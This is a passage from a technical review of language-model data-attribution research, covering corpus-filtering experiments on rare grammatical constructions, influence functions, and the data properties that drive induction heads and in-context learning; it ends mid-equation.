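Branching from a checkpoint saves most of the training and makes pairing much more effective, since each pair shares a long history. Sellam and colleagues continued each of their 25 BERT models for 50,000 steps on text with swapped gender pronouns. The average correlation with employment statistics fell from 0.42 to 0.26, a clear effect (p = 0.001) despite the large differences between seeds. They also trained 25 models from scratch on the swapped text for 2 million steps each, and the correlation fell to 0.19. That further reduction was not statistically significant when they allowed for chance in both the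 seeds and the 60 occupations (p = 0.13), though it would have been if they had counted only the seeds (p = 0.005). Branching showed that new data can weaken an existing bias, but measuring how much of the bias forms without the original data required training from scratch. Zhao and colleagues' method of resetting the last layers has a similar limit, because the layers below keep what they learned.

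Na and colleagues propose a way to avoid training a new model for every combination of data. They train one model on each part of the corpus, then average the weights of the models for the parts in a given combination. To simulate removing a part, they leave its model out of the average. For combinations of two scientific fields, the prediction errors of these merged models correlated at 0.984 with those of models trained on both fields together. Evaluating all 231 pairs of 22 fields this way would take 640 GPU-hours, compared with 2,688 for training a model on every pair.

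All of the merged models shared the same initial training on 42 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. Without this shared start, averaging would probably fail, because corresponding units are in different positions in separately initialized networks. But the shared training may also have already given every model the feature under study. Merging also can't easily reproduce what a network learns only by seeing two kinds of text together. Na and colleagues tested prediction error, not particular abilities or circuits. The method is therefore more useful for choosing which removals to study in a full experiment than for replacing that experiment.

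Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a given example were removed from its training data, without retraining the model. Seed variance is still a problem because, as Sindlinger and colleagues point out, the effect of removing one example is highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining.

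## Removing a grammatical construction from the training text

The phrase "a beautiful five days" is unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and numbers normally come before adjectives, as in "five beautiful days". People accept phrases like this, though they rarely hear them. Misra and Mahowald's filter found 2,448 instances of the construction in about 11.5 million utterances, or 0.02%. Their corpus mixes transcribed speech, subtitles, children's books and encyclopedia text, and contains 100 million words, about as many as a person hears while growing up.

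After deleting the phrases and restoring the number of tokens, the researchers trained Transformers with 97 million parameters for up to 20 passes over the data. For each version of the corpus, they tried four learning rates, which set the size of the weight changes, and then trained two more models with different random seeds at the best rate. The study took 114 runs of 21 hours each. Tuning the learning rate separately for each corpus avoids favoring the baseline, but the models may differ in learning rate as well as in data.

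### Scoring the phrase

The test has 2,027 items, all of which people had rated above 7 out of 10 for acceptability, and none of the test phrases occurs in the corpus. For "a beautiful five days", the four faulty versions would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The score of a phrase C is

score(C) = (1/|C|) log [ p_model(C | preceding words) / p_freq(C) ]

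where |C| is its length and p_freq is the probability expected from word frequencies alone. A model gets an item right only if the correct phrase outscores all four others.

Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin flips (1/2⁴). But every comparison involves the same correct phrase, so a model that scored the five versions at random would rank the correct one first 20% of the time. Models trained without the phrase scored 47%, well above either figure. Simple models that predict each word from only the previous one or three words scored 0%, even with the phrase in their training data, so short memorized sequences don't explain the result. Llama-2-7B, a much larger model trained on far more text, scored 83%, compared with about 70% for the small models trained on the full corpus.

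Models trained on phrases like "five beautiful a days" in place of phrases like "a beautiful five days" scored 37% on the scrambled order but about 43% on the real one, which they had not seen. They therefore learned more about the real order from the rest of the corpus than about the scrambled order from thousands of examples. People reject "a blue five pencils" because "blue" describes each pencil rather than the group, and models trained without the construction also gave such phrases lower scores.

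### Related phrases and varied examples

To find out where this knowledge came from, Misra and Mahowald removed related phrases as well. These included phrases like "a few days", which also combine "a" with a plural noun, and plural measurements used as a single thing, as in "five miles is a long way". Removing such phrases made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average.

A third candidate, which has little to do with grammar, is that adjectives follow "a" or "an" 14.6 times as often as numbers do. This could be enough to favor "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". Removing 571,874 utterances so that adjectives and numbers followed "a" or "an" equally often also lowered the scores substantially. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days", which look most like the construction, had almost no effect. Removing as much text at random lowered the scores less than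 the removals that had substantial effects. These results are average scores, not accuracies, so they don't show how much of the 47% each kind of phrase accounts for.

When the 2,448 real phrases stayed in the corpus, removing related phrases harmed the models' performance much less. Misra and Mahowald also split the real phrases into two halves of 1,224, one with many different words and one with more repetition, and trained models on each half. Models trained on more varied adjectives and nouns gave higher scores to new phrases, while varying the numbers made little difference. Variety may not be the only cause, because the repetitive half contains many near-fixed expressions such as "a great many years", and models may learn less from these about phrases like "a beautiful five days", however often they occur.

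### How many phrases did the filter miss?

All of this depends on how thoroughly the filter removed the phrase. Misra and Mahowald developed it in three rounds. In each round, they used a deliberately loose search to collect sentences with "a", "an" or "another" before a number and a plural noun, then read a sample by hand. The first filter caught 29 of 49 real instances, the second 18 of 24, and the final one 17 of 18, missing only a sentence that had "pound" by mistake for "pounds".

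If r is the share of real instances that the filter catches, the expected number still in the corpus is

missed = found × (1 − r) / r = 2,448 × 1/17 = 144

But eighteen cases give a very imprecise estimate. The exact 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0.1% to 27%, or from 3 to about 920 missed phrases. Even if the typo doesn't count as a miss, the upper limit is about 590. Leong and Linzen's study of passives had a similar miss rate, but they checked 500 cases, which narrowed their interval to between 3.1% and 6.8%.

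Misra and Mahowald assumed 300 stray phrases in their leakage test, which is twice the best estimate, but the hand check does not rule out that many. If the filter had missed 300, a sample of 18 real instances would still contain at most one miss about 40% of the time. To rule out more than 300, they would have needed about 32 real instances with no misses. At the rate they were finding them, that meant reading about 1,800 sentences instead of 1,000.

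The test is also less direct than it seems. It replaced 300 real phrases with scrambled ones and left the other 2,148 in the corpus. The models barely learned the scrambled order, which suggests that they learn little from 300 stray phrases. But the corpus had seven times as many real phrases contradicting that order. A real phrase that slipped through the filter has no such counterexamples, and phrases like "a few days" reinforce it. A better test would deliberately leave 150, 300 or 900 real phrases in the filtered corpus and measure how far accuracy rises above 47%.

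Leakage may even have exaggerated the effect of related phrases. The filter for "a few days" matches "a" attached to a plural noun, and balancing adjectives against numbers removed 93% of the places where an adjective follows "a" or "an". Both steps probably removed many leftover phrases of the kind under study. The filter for "the beautiful five days" reused the original pattern, so it would have missed the same leftovers, and this removal had almost no effect. Removing leftovers probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because removing the measurement phrases also lowered scores when the real phrases were still in the corpus, where a hundred more or fewer would hardly matter.

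If the filter missed about 144 phrases, the 47% figure is probably only slightly too high, especially as missed phrases tend to be unusual. If it missed 900, the figure could be much too high, since 1,224 real phrases were enough to raise scores part of the way to the full-corpus level.

### Fifteen constructions, two kinds of network

A result for one rare phrase might not hold for other constructions. Patil and colleagues trained five Transformers and five LSTMs on each of their 15 filtered corpora and on the unfiltered one, 160 models in all. An LSTM is an older kind of network without attention heads. It reads one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. Models of both kinds had about 67 million parameters.

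Accuracy on tests of the removed construction fell by an average of 4.6 percentage points for Transformers and 5.4 for LSTMs, which is not a significant difference. Transformers were better at predicting ordinary text, but this advantage didn't carry over to removed constructions. The two could still differ widely on individual constructions.

| Test pair for the removed construction | Transformer accuracy | LSTM accuracy |
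|---|---|---|
| A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | 82.1% → 74.2% | 81.3% → 58.1% |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 92.4% → 63.1% | 98.4% → 91.5% |
| Tara thinks that she / herself sounded like Wayne | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 99.9% |

Transformers outperformed LSTMs when trained without the first construction, but LSTMs did better when trained without the second. Whether the remaining text is enough therefore depends on the network's inductive bias as well as on the text.

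The small average loss also understates the importance of direct evidence. In the last row, the Transformers' average gap in log-probability between the right and wrong sentence shrank from 8.3 to 4.5, but accuracy hardly changed because the gap had been so large. Both kinds of baseline also had little knowledge to lose on 3 of the 31 targeted tests, where they scored below 50%.

The baseline scores are reproducible. Dai and colleagues used the same recipe to train five new Transformers on the full corpus, and the new models' accuracy differed from that of the published models by a median of 0.5 points across the 15 constructions.

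### How often a word appears in each form

Leong and Linzen studied verbs that resist the passive, such as "last". They first had 60 English speakers rate active and passive sentences from 0 to 100. The passive lowered ratings by 62 points for verbs of duration like "last", and by 9 for verbs like "hit". Across 28 verbs, the drop in human ratings correlated at 0.91 with the drop in the models' scores. On an older and noisier set of ratings for 475 verbs, the correlation was only 0.42.

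Leong and Linzen deleted passive uses of verbs like "drop" from the training text so that their active-to-passive ratio matched that of verbs like "last". In models trained on the altered text, the gap between active and passive scores for verbs like "drop" grew by 2 to 4 points on a log-probability scale. The deletions also removed direct evidence that "was dropped" is acceptable, so the result doesn't show that the models inferred anything from the ratio.

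Their invented verb avoids this problem because it never appeared in the passive. As it occurred more often in active sentences, its passive scores rose too, but more slowly than its active scores, so the gap between them grew. The models learned the verb mainly in the form they had seen, which is different from learning that the other form is wrong.

The invented verb gives weaker support to the idea that verbs allow the passive more readily if they describe doing something to an object. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.049) and went in the wrong direction, since the verb lost more in the passive when the models had learned it from sentences with strongly affected objects. Leong and Linzen still count this as support, and they describe the effect in the opposite direction in their general discussion. They also tested each version of the verb only on its own kind of sentence, so the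 difference could come from the test sentences.

Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) varied verb frequency over a much wider range in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs from 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, then put back just enough for each singular and plural form to occur a chosen number of times, from 1 to 10,000. They trained a new BERT for each number and tested whether it preferred the singular or plural form, such as "adds" or "add", after a given subject. Errors fell steadily as the verbs became more common. BERT needed roughly 10 to 100 examples to learn whether a form was singular or plural, although in principle one sentence like "All of the dogs dax" would be enough.

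Next, they kept one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other. The more common the other form was, the more often BERT wrongly chose it. Probes suggest that errors on rare verbs have a different cause from errors due to one form being more common. For rare verbs, the probe often failed too, so the network had not properly encoded which form was which. When one form was merely much more common than the other, the probe did as well as before, but BERT still tended to choose the common form.

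Even so, BERT had learned more than a list of word pairs. In ordinary sentences, a model trained on the unaltered frequencies made errors on 3.3% of subject-verb pairs that had occurred together in training and 8.8% of pairs that never had. A model that had only memorized pairs would get half of the second group wrong.

### Invented words that models fail to learn

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* They added sentences with invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia, rather than removing a construction, and trained a small model that fills in blanks. Each invented word was an arbitrary tag that the model treated as a single token, and it appeared in 0 to 100 training sentences. They then tested whether the model had learned the word's grammatical properties.

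One test pair was "Blick has devoted herself" and "Blick has devoted himself", where "Blick" is an invented name. Training on the correct test sentence itself generally worked, though more slowly for some constructions than for others. Training on a sentence with the same structure but different words ("Blick is painting herself") worked for only four of the seven constructions, not including this one. Training on a sentence with a different structure ("Blick judges her work") rarely helped.

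In one case, training on examples sharply reduced the models' accuracy. The examples were sentences like "Every lion hunts what no prey can blick", which shows that "blick" takes an object because "what" is its object. Without any examples, models preferred the version of the test sentence with an object about 90% of the time. Oba and colleagues suggest that the trained models had learned something simpler, that nothing follows "blick".

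Dai and colleagues cite three more papers, by Howitt and others (2024), Lan and others (2026) and Zhou and others (2026), in which models fail to generalize to some constructions. At least two of these papers concern filler-gap dependencies, such as the link between "what" and the missing object of "buy" in "What did she buy?" None of Patil and colleagues' filters targeted these dependencies, so their models' success with other constructions doesn't conflict with such failures.

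### Why the results differ

Oba and colleagues' follow-up gives the clearest explanation for their results. In the main experiment, invented words looked the same in the singular and the plural. When the researchers added an "s" to the plural, accuracy at choosing between "this" and "these" rose from 47% to 80.5%, even with no training examples of the word. With invented words that also looked like English, accuracy was about 90%. The models had a general rule for plurals, but the main experiment had removed the cue it depends on. The missing "s" can't explain the failure with "herself", since English names have no ending for gender.

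The experiments also withhold different things. In "a beautiful five days", every word is familiar and only the combination is missing from the training text. With an invented word, the model has to learn everything about the word from at most 100 sentences. Wei and colleagues' BERT needed about that many just to learn whether a verb form was singular, and Leong and Linzen's invented verb needed ten times as many to score like an ordinary one. Oba and colleagues also used a different kind of model and about a sixth as much text as Misra and Mahowald, and either difference could have made generalization harder.

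Most importantly, Oba and colleagues added sentences to test whether one kind of indirect evidence is enough to learn a word's properties, while Misra and Mahowald, like Patil and colleagues, removed sentences to test whether the rest of the corpus is enough to learn a construction. A model can fail the first test and pass the second because real text contains many kinds of indirect evidence. An experiment that gave the invented words normal endings, put them in a 100-million-word corpus and went well past 100 examples would show how much of the disagreement remains.

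These experiments, from 2021 to 2024, mostly tested whether models can learn a construction without direct evidence. Later work, such as Yao and colleagues' experiments with datives and Wang and colleagues' with verbs like "laugh", has focused on how much each source of evidence contributes. In 2026, Dai and colleagues identified indirect evidence for all 15 of Patil and colleagues' constructions, and removing that evidence lowered accuracy on every one.

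## Finding which remaining data taught the pattern

A model that learns a construction without direct evidence of it must have learned it from something else. Misra and Mahowald looked for the source by removing phrases they already suspected, such as "a few days". This can test a guess, but it can't find a source that nobody thought of. Testing each remaining sentence separately would take millions of training runs, but influence functions, a technique from statistics, rank all the sentences using a single trained model.

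### How an influence function works

Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimize the average loss J(θ) over N sentences, where the loss L(z, θ) is the model's prediction error on sentence z. Now give one sentence z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The best weights shift slightly, to θ_ε. At a minimum all slopes are zero, so

∇J(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

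where ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Deleting the sentence corresponds to ε = −1/N. If f is the quantity of interest, such as the model's loss on a set of grammar tests, the estimated effect of the deletion is

change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A positive value means that the test loss would rise without the sentence, so the sentence was helping.

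H is the Hessian, a table that records how the slope for each weight changes as any other weight changes. It accounts for how much the rest of the data limits changes to the weights. In a model with a single weight, H is the curvature h of the loss, and deleting a sentence with slope g moves the weight by g/(Nh). If the loss is sharply curved, the weight hardly shifts, because even a small move harms predictions elsewhere. With a hundredth of that curvature, the weight would move a hundred times as far. Without the Hessian, the formula would compare only the directions in which the sentence and the test push the weights.

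The formula needs the inverse of the Hessian, but the full Hessian is far too big to use, with about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries for a model with 67 million weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC leaves out interactions between layers and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two small tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs then needs about 1.2 million entries instead of 348 billion. EK-FAC also corrects the estimated curvature along each of the resulting directions.

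### Why the estimate doesn't predict retraining

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neither is true of a neural network. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) tested the estimates by deleting single training examples and retraining. For five networks that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between the estimated and actual change in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45.

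Most of the mismatch came from three differences between the formula and real retraining. The formula starts from the trained network, while retraining starts from the original random weights and may arrive at a different solution. Training usually stops early, so some of the change after retraining does not come from the missing example. Researchers also add a constant, called damping, to the Hessian's diagonal to make the matrix invertible, and this in effect holds the weights near their current values.

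Bae and colleagues showed that influence functions instead estimate fairly well what would happen if the trained network unlearned one example while keeping its weights and its other predictions roughly the same. For the same five networks, the estimates correlated with this outcome at 0.81 to 0.99. But the formula also assumes that the response is linear, and the error from this assumption grew sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more examples, which is a problem for retraining experiments because they remove thousands.

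Influence functions describe only small changes around a finished network, which is their most serious limitation for research on where features come from. Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss the formation of complex circuits for this reason. A sentence that helped start a circuit early in training may have little influence on the weights at the end.

### Removing the most influential sentences

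Dai and colleagues therefore used influence scores only to choose sentences, and retrained to find out whether the choice was right. They worked with Patil and colleagues' 15 constructions and their own five baseline models. Accuracy on minimal pairs can't serve as f, because it jumps from wrong to right and has no useful slope. Instead they used

loss = −log σ(m)

where m is the log-probability of the acceptable sentence minus that of the unacceptable one, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Pairs that the model gets wrong count most, and pairs that it gets right by a wide margin hardly count at all. A pair with m = 5 has about 1/75 of the weight of a pair with m = 0.

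For each construction and baseline, they set aside the sentences that matched Patil and colleagues' filter and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They removed these sentences, trained a new model, and tested it on minimal pairs not used in the selection. In all 75 comparisons, accuracy fell further than it did after removing matched random sentences. Averaged over the five models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

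| Test pair | Accuracy without matched sentences | Accuracy without influential sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The dress / dresses crumples | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| Craig explored that grocery store / stores | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 83.9% | 42.0% |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 50.7% | 6.3% |

Removing a construction's influential sentences lowered the score on that construction by a median of 11.4 points from the baseline, while removing another construction's influential sentences lowered it by 0.3.

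Lost knowledge can't explain the last row of the table. A model that knows nothing about the construction should score around 50%, whereas a model that scores 6.3% nearly always prefers the wrong sentence. The selection removed the text that pushed the model toward the right answer and left the text that pushed it toward the wrong one. This kind of selection might reverse almost any weak preference, including one with no grammatical basis. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for poorly learned constructions, the removal may only shift preferences tied to the wording of the test sentences. Running the same procedure on pairs of equally acceptable sentences would show how far an arbitrary preference can move. The results for agreement are easier to interpret, since the baselines knew the rule well and the retrained models still scored far above chance.

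### What the influential sentences have in common

Dai and colleagues split each filter into its separate conditions to describe the sentences they had found. One filter selects sentences with a word like "themselves" whose verb has a subject containing a relative clause, as in "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". The sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" meets only some of the conditions, because it has the right kind of word and a subject but no relative clause. In the 11 constructions where such partial matches could vary, the influential sentences met the structural conditions at 1.3 to 62 times the rate of the matched sentences, with a median of 4.7.

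Constructions of the same grammatical type also shared more of their evidence. Their sets of 60,000 sentences overlapped by an average of 11.7%, compared with 5.8% for constructions of different types. When Dai and colleagues grouped the constructions by overlap alone, they recovered three of the five types that had more than one member.

Some of this evidence is indirect only because of how the filter works. For example, "It is not positioned to compete with those products" plainly shows "those" agreeing with a plural noun. The sentence passed the filter because "products" was not among the nouns in the test items, so it is evidence only that the model generalizes from some nouns to others.

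Direct evidence made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences in the full ranking, and the median was 5.7%. Dai and colleagues suggest that models may rely on it only modestly, but the share is also limited by how many examples the corpus contains. For questions like "Should I ever join?", direct evidence was 1.2% of the top 20,000 sentences and 0.2% of the top 120,000. Both come to about 240 sentences, roughly as many as the filter found in the whole corpus, so nearly all the direct evidence apparently ranked in the top 20,000.

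For each of the five constructions with at least 60,000 direct examples, they also removed 60,000 of those examples, which did less harm than removing the indirect ones. This comparison is biased toward indirect evidence, because they picked the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence.

### Removing the direct evidence at a larger scale

Sindlinger and colleagues removed the direct evidence for four grammatical patterns from the training text and trained a model on the rest. They also asked whether influence functions, applied to a model trained on the full text, would identify the removed sentences. Their training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The table gives accuracy on minimal pairs for models trained on the full and the filtered text.

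| Example of the pattern | 68 million tokens | 1.3 billion tokens | 5.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt himself | 58.1% → 61.7% | 74.7% → 30.5% | 75.0% → 49.9% |
| I'm not playing anymore | 34.0% → 18.0% | 73.0% → 46.0% | 86.0% → 54.0% |
| Which girls ran? | 21.8% → 12.6% | 39.3% → 27.8% | 58.7% → 44.5% |
| There are few cars | 91.7% → 68.5% | 98.1% → 93.4% | 98.1% → 91.3% |

After filtering, models at the two larger sizes scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing on three of the four patterns. For two of the three, the low scores are not strong evidence that models need direct examples, because the filtered models never saw the relevant words and so could not have learned to use them from indirect evidence either. According to the appendix, filters based on sentence structure had missed too much, so for these two patterns Sindlinger and colleagues removed every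 sentence that contained "himself" or "herself", or a word like "anymore" that usually needs a negation.

Irrelevant details can then decide the score. The tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens but keeps the other words of its kind whole, and longer sequences tend to get lower total probabilities. On another set of tests, which included pairs like "Many skateboards also roll" and "Many skateboards ever roll", a filtered model trained on 130 million tokens scored 63.0%, compared with 47.3% for the full model, because the unknown word made the wrong sentence improbable. Sindlinger and colleagues noticed this problem and chose different test pairs, but the model still has to score sentences containing a word it has never read.

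The other two filters did use sentence structure, but they missed some of their targets. In a hand-checked sample of 100 candidate sentences for each pattern, the filters caught 62% of questions like "Which girls ran?" and 78% of sentences like "There are few cars". If 22% of the "There are few cars" sentences remained in the largest corpus, it would still contain about 18 times as many as the unfiltered 68-million-token corpus. The full model trained on that small corpus scored 91.7%, so the missed sentences alone could explain the 91.3% in the bottom right of the table. The "Which girls ran?" result suggests that direct examples matter, since accuracy fell by 14 points even though the filter missed more than a third of them. But each condition had only one seed, the full and filtered models read their data in different orders, and there was no matched control.

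### Facts that survive filtering

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings. For each fact the full model had learned, they removed every sentence that mentioned both names. If either name appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences, they also removed every sentence that mentioned only that name. Among 601 facts with enough support in the 5.6-billion-token corpus, accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1%. It fell from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia and by 9.1 points in the 1.3-billion-token corpus.

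The drop is only 3.7 points because the full model got few facts right in the first place. The filtered model failed on 52 of those 113 facts (46%), but got 30 right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. With "Warsaw" gone, for example, the model may answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. The gains could also be due to chance, since a second full model would have gotten a somewhat different set of facts right. In that case, chance probably caused about 30 of the losses too, leaving about 22 due to the filter. Training a second model on the full corpus with a different seed would settle this.

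### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Indirect evidence looks powerful in one study and nearly useless in the other, but the researchers removed different data. Dai and colleagues removed the indirect sentences but kept all the direct evidence, so their result shows that indirect evidence contributes even when direct examples are available, not that it is enough without them. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether indirect evidence is enough on its own, but for two patterns they also removed the words that this evidence would have had to be about.

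The two studies also classify evidence differently. For Dai and colleagues, whose filter matched only about 0.01% of the corpus for that construction, the sentence about ESPN's personalities is indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues' filter would have deleted it as direct evidence, along with everything else containing "themselves". A model can therefore learn to handle "themselves" after a complicated subject from simpler sentences with the same word, and fail when those are removed too. This explanation is consistent with both results and doesn't require the difference in corpus size.

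### What influence scores can replace

Researchers can use influence scores, rather than guesses, to decide where to look in the remaining data. Dai and colleagues scored the whole corpus for 15 constructions and five models in about 190 GPU-hours, while training the models took about 5,700 GPU-hours on faster processors. The ranking also turned up sentences that a linguist might not have thought to remove.

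The rankings are not reliable enough to replace removing the data. For each test item, Sindlinger and colleagues checked the ten sentences ranked highest by their best method for grammar. For "There are few cars", 86% contained the pattern, but for "The boy hurt himself" only 30% did, while a plain search for shared words (BM25) scored 100%. On the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Many were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because the method scales every sentence's gradient to the same length, so a single name in a short sentence counts heavily.

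Attribution is also harder when many documents teach the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented functions and varied how many documents described each one. With one document per function, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. With 50, only 45% of the right documents were among the top 50. A grammatical pattern may have thousands of examples. The difficulty arises partly because a token's gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident about it, so the most informative word in a document may add little to the document's score. Yu and colleagues corrected for this and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. On a separate set of real facts, removing the top-ranked documents and retraining then lowered accuracy by 46%, compared with 30% using the usual scores,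 which had therefore missed many documents that mattered.

Influence scores also don't measure how much a model would lose if the data were removed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data.

Explaining how a model learns a construction without direct evidence would require combining the two designs. A researcher would first remove the direct evidence while keeping its words elsewhere in the corpus, then compute influence scores on the filtered model, because it may learn the construction from different sentences than a model that had direct examples. The researcher would then remove the top-ranked sentences and retrain, with a matched control. With five seeds, this would take 15 training runs for one construction, or about 310 GPU-hours at the scale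 Dai and colleagues used.

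## Which properties of data make in-context learning and induction heads form

Influence functions may miss circuits that form early in training, such as induction heads, which usually appear within the first few billion tokens. Models develop these heads without being trained specifically to have them. To find out where the heads come from, researchers have varied the statistics of the training data and checked whether they still form.

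Much of the interest in induction heads comes from their link to in-context learning. For example, a language model given several English words with their French translations can often translate the next word with no change to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures in-context learning more broadly, as the difference in prediction error between the 500th token of a text and the 50th. Learning from examples in the prompt may depend on different mechanisms from those that produce this difference in error. Aoyama and colleagues cite work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) that attributes learning from examples to a different set of heads.

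### How the induction circuit works

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". In an early layer, a head at each position attends to the previous token and copies information about it into the current position. The activations at "sat" then encode that the previous token was "cat". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" attends to positions whose previous token was "cat". It therefore attends to "sat" and raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

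These two steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. They normally require two layers, because the later head uses the earlier head's output. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in Transformers with two attention layers but not in those with one.

To detect such heads, researchers give the model a sequence of n random tokens twice in a row. The prefix-matching score of a head is

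PS = (1/n) Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summed over i from n + 1 to 2n

where a(i, j) is the share of attention that the head at position i gives to position j. With n = 50, token 51 is the same as token 1, so the score counts how much attention position 51 gives to position 2. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1. Because the tokens are random, memorized phrases can't help.

The score measures only where a head attends, while Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires the head to raise the probability of the token it attends to. When the text is very short, a head can also get a high score by chance. Aoyama and colleagues calculate that in a context of four tokens, a head would need a score of 0.72 to be distinguishable from random attention.

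Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improves sharply. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning. Their evidence for large models is mostly correlational. These results don't show which property of the training text produced the heads.

### Handwritten characters in sequences

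In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied this question with artificial sequences whose statistics they could set. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each sequence has eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the model must predict. The labels are numbers, and in the standard setup each character keeps the same number throughout training.

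In a "bursty" sequence, the ninth character also appears three times among the first eight. One other character also appears three times among those eight, so that the model can't succeed by giving the most common label. In the remaining sequences, all characters are drawn at random.

A model can solve a bursty sequence by remembering the character's label, which is called in-weights learning, or by finding the same character earlier in the sequence and copying its label. Both methods give the right answer in training, as both rules did in Qin and colleagues' experiment. Chan and colleagues tested for each method separately. The in-context test shows four examples each of two new characters, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random for each sequence, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The in-weights test uses familiar characters with their usual labels, but the ninth character never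 appears among the first eight. Guessing is right about once in 1,600 tries.

Chan and colleagues varied the data in five ways:

- **Burstiness.** A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning.
- **Number of characters.** With 90% bursty sequences, going from 100 to 1,600 characters had the same two effects. Rotating and mirroring the images to get 12,800 characters strengthened both.
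- **Changing labels.** Each character had several possible labels, and each sequence used one of them consistently. More labels per character meant more in-context learning.
- **Variation within a character.** In-context learning was weakest when every character had a single fixed image. It increased when the researchers added random noise to the pixels or used all 20 drawings.
- **Skewed frequencies.** Making some characters much more common than others allowed a model to learn in both ways.

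The effect of variation surprised them, since varied drawings should make it harder to match one image to another. But variation also makes the labels harder to memorize, as does adding characters or changing their labels. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, tested this explanation more directly. Their models showed no in-context learning with only 200 characters, which were easy to memorize. They then gave the ninth character a wrong label in 20% of sequences, and gave it the same wrong label where it appeared earlier in the sequence. In-context learning improved substantially, although the number of characters and the share of bursty sequences did not change.

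### When a model learns in both ways

As long as all characters were equally common, no model in Chan and colleagues' experiments kept both abilities. Large language models do have both, so they tried a distribution closer to that of words. If x is a character's rank, with 1 for the most common, its probability is

p(x) ∝ 1 / x^α

When the Zipf exponent α is 0, all characters are equally common, and models learned only from context. Higher values of α strengthened in-weights learning of the common characters and weakened in-context learning. At α = 3, the three most common characters make up 97% of the data. At α = 1, a model did well on both tests, at least for the ten most common characters, but it never memorized the rare ones. With 12,800 characters in the set, the ten most common make up about 29% of the data, so they appear often enough for the model to memorize them, while copying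 from context still helps with the thousands of rare characters.

The result is suggestive because word frequencies in many languages also follow this formula with α close to 1, but Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training setup.

The architecture mattered as well. The researchers trained LSTMs and a simpler kind of recurrent network on the same sequences, with the same depth, layer size and number of parameters as the Transformer. None of these networks did better than chance on the in-context test with any of the settings tried. They were also worse than the Transformer at in-weights learning, so a stronger tendency to memorize doesn't explain their failure. Transformers trained on data without the right properties failed too, so neither the data nor the architecture was enough alone.

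### Why the ability appears suddenly

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced the main effects in a much smaller network with two single-head attention layers followed by a classifier, using random lists of numbers in place of images. In-context learning again increased with burstiness, the number of classes and the variation within them, and α = 1 again allowed both kinds of learning. Reddy then replaced the attention layers with a simplified induction head with only two adjustable numbers. The simplified model depended on the data in the same way, which is strong evidence that the induction head is responsible for this dependence.

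In the small network, accuracy on new items first rises slowly and then jumps to nearly 100%. During the slow stage, the network learns that the answer is always one of the labels in the sequence. With 32 labels in total and 8 in each sequence, choosing at random among those 8 raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. The induction head forms at the same time as the jump.

Reddy explains the jump with three numbers that all start at zero. The number a sets how strongly each label attends to the item just before it, b sets how strongly the final item attends to a label whose preceding item matches, and c measures how well the classifier recognizes labels. For N labels in the sequence and L in total,

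y = b e^a / (e^a + N)

z = c (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)

z′ = c e^y / (e^y + 2N)

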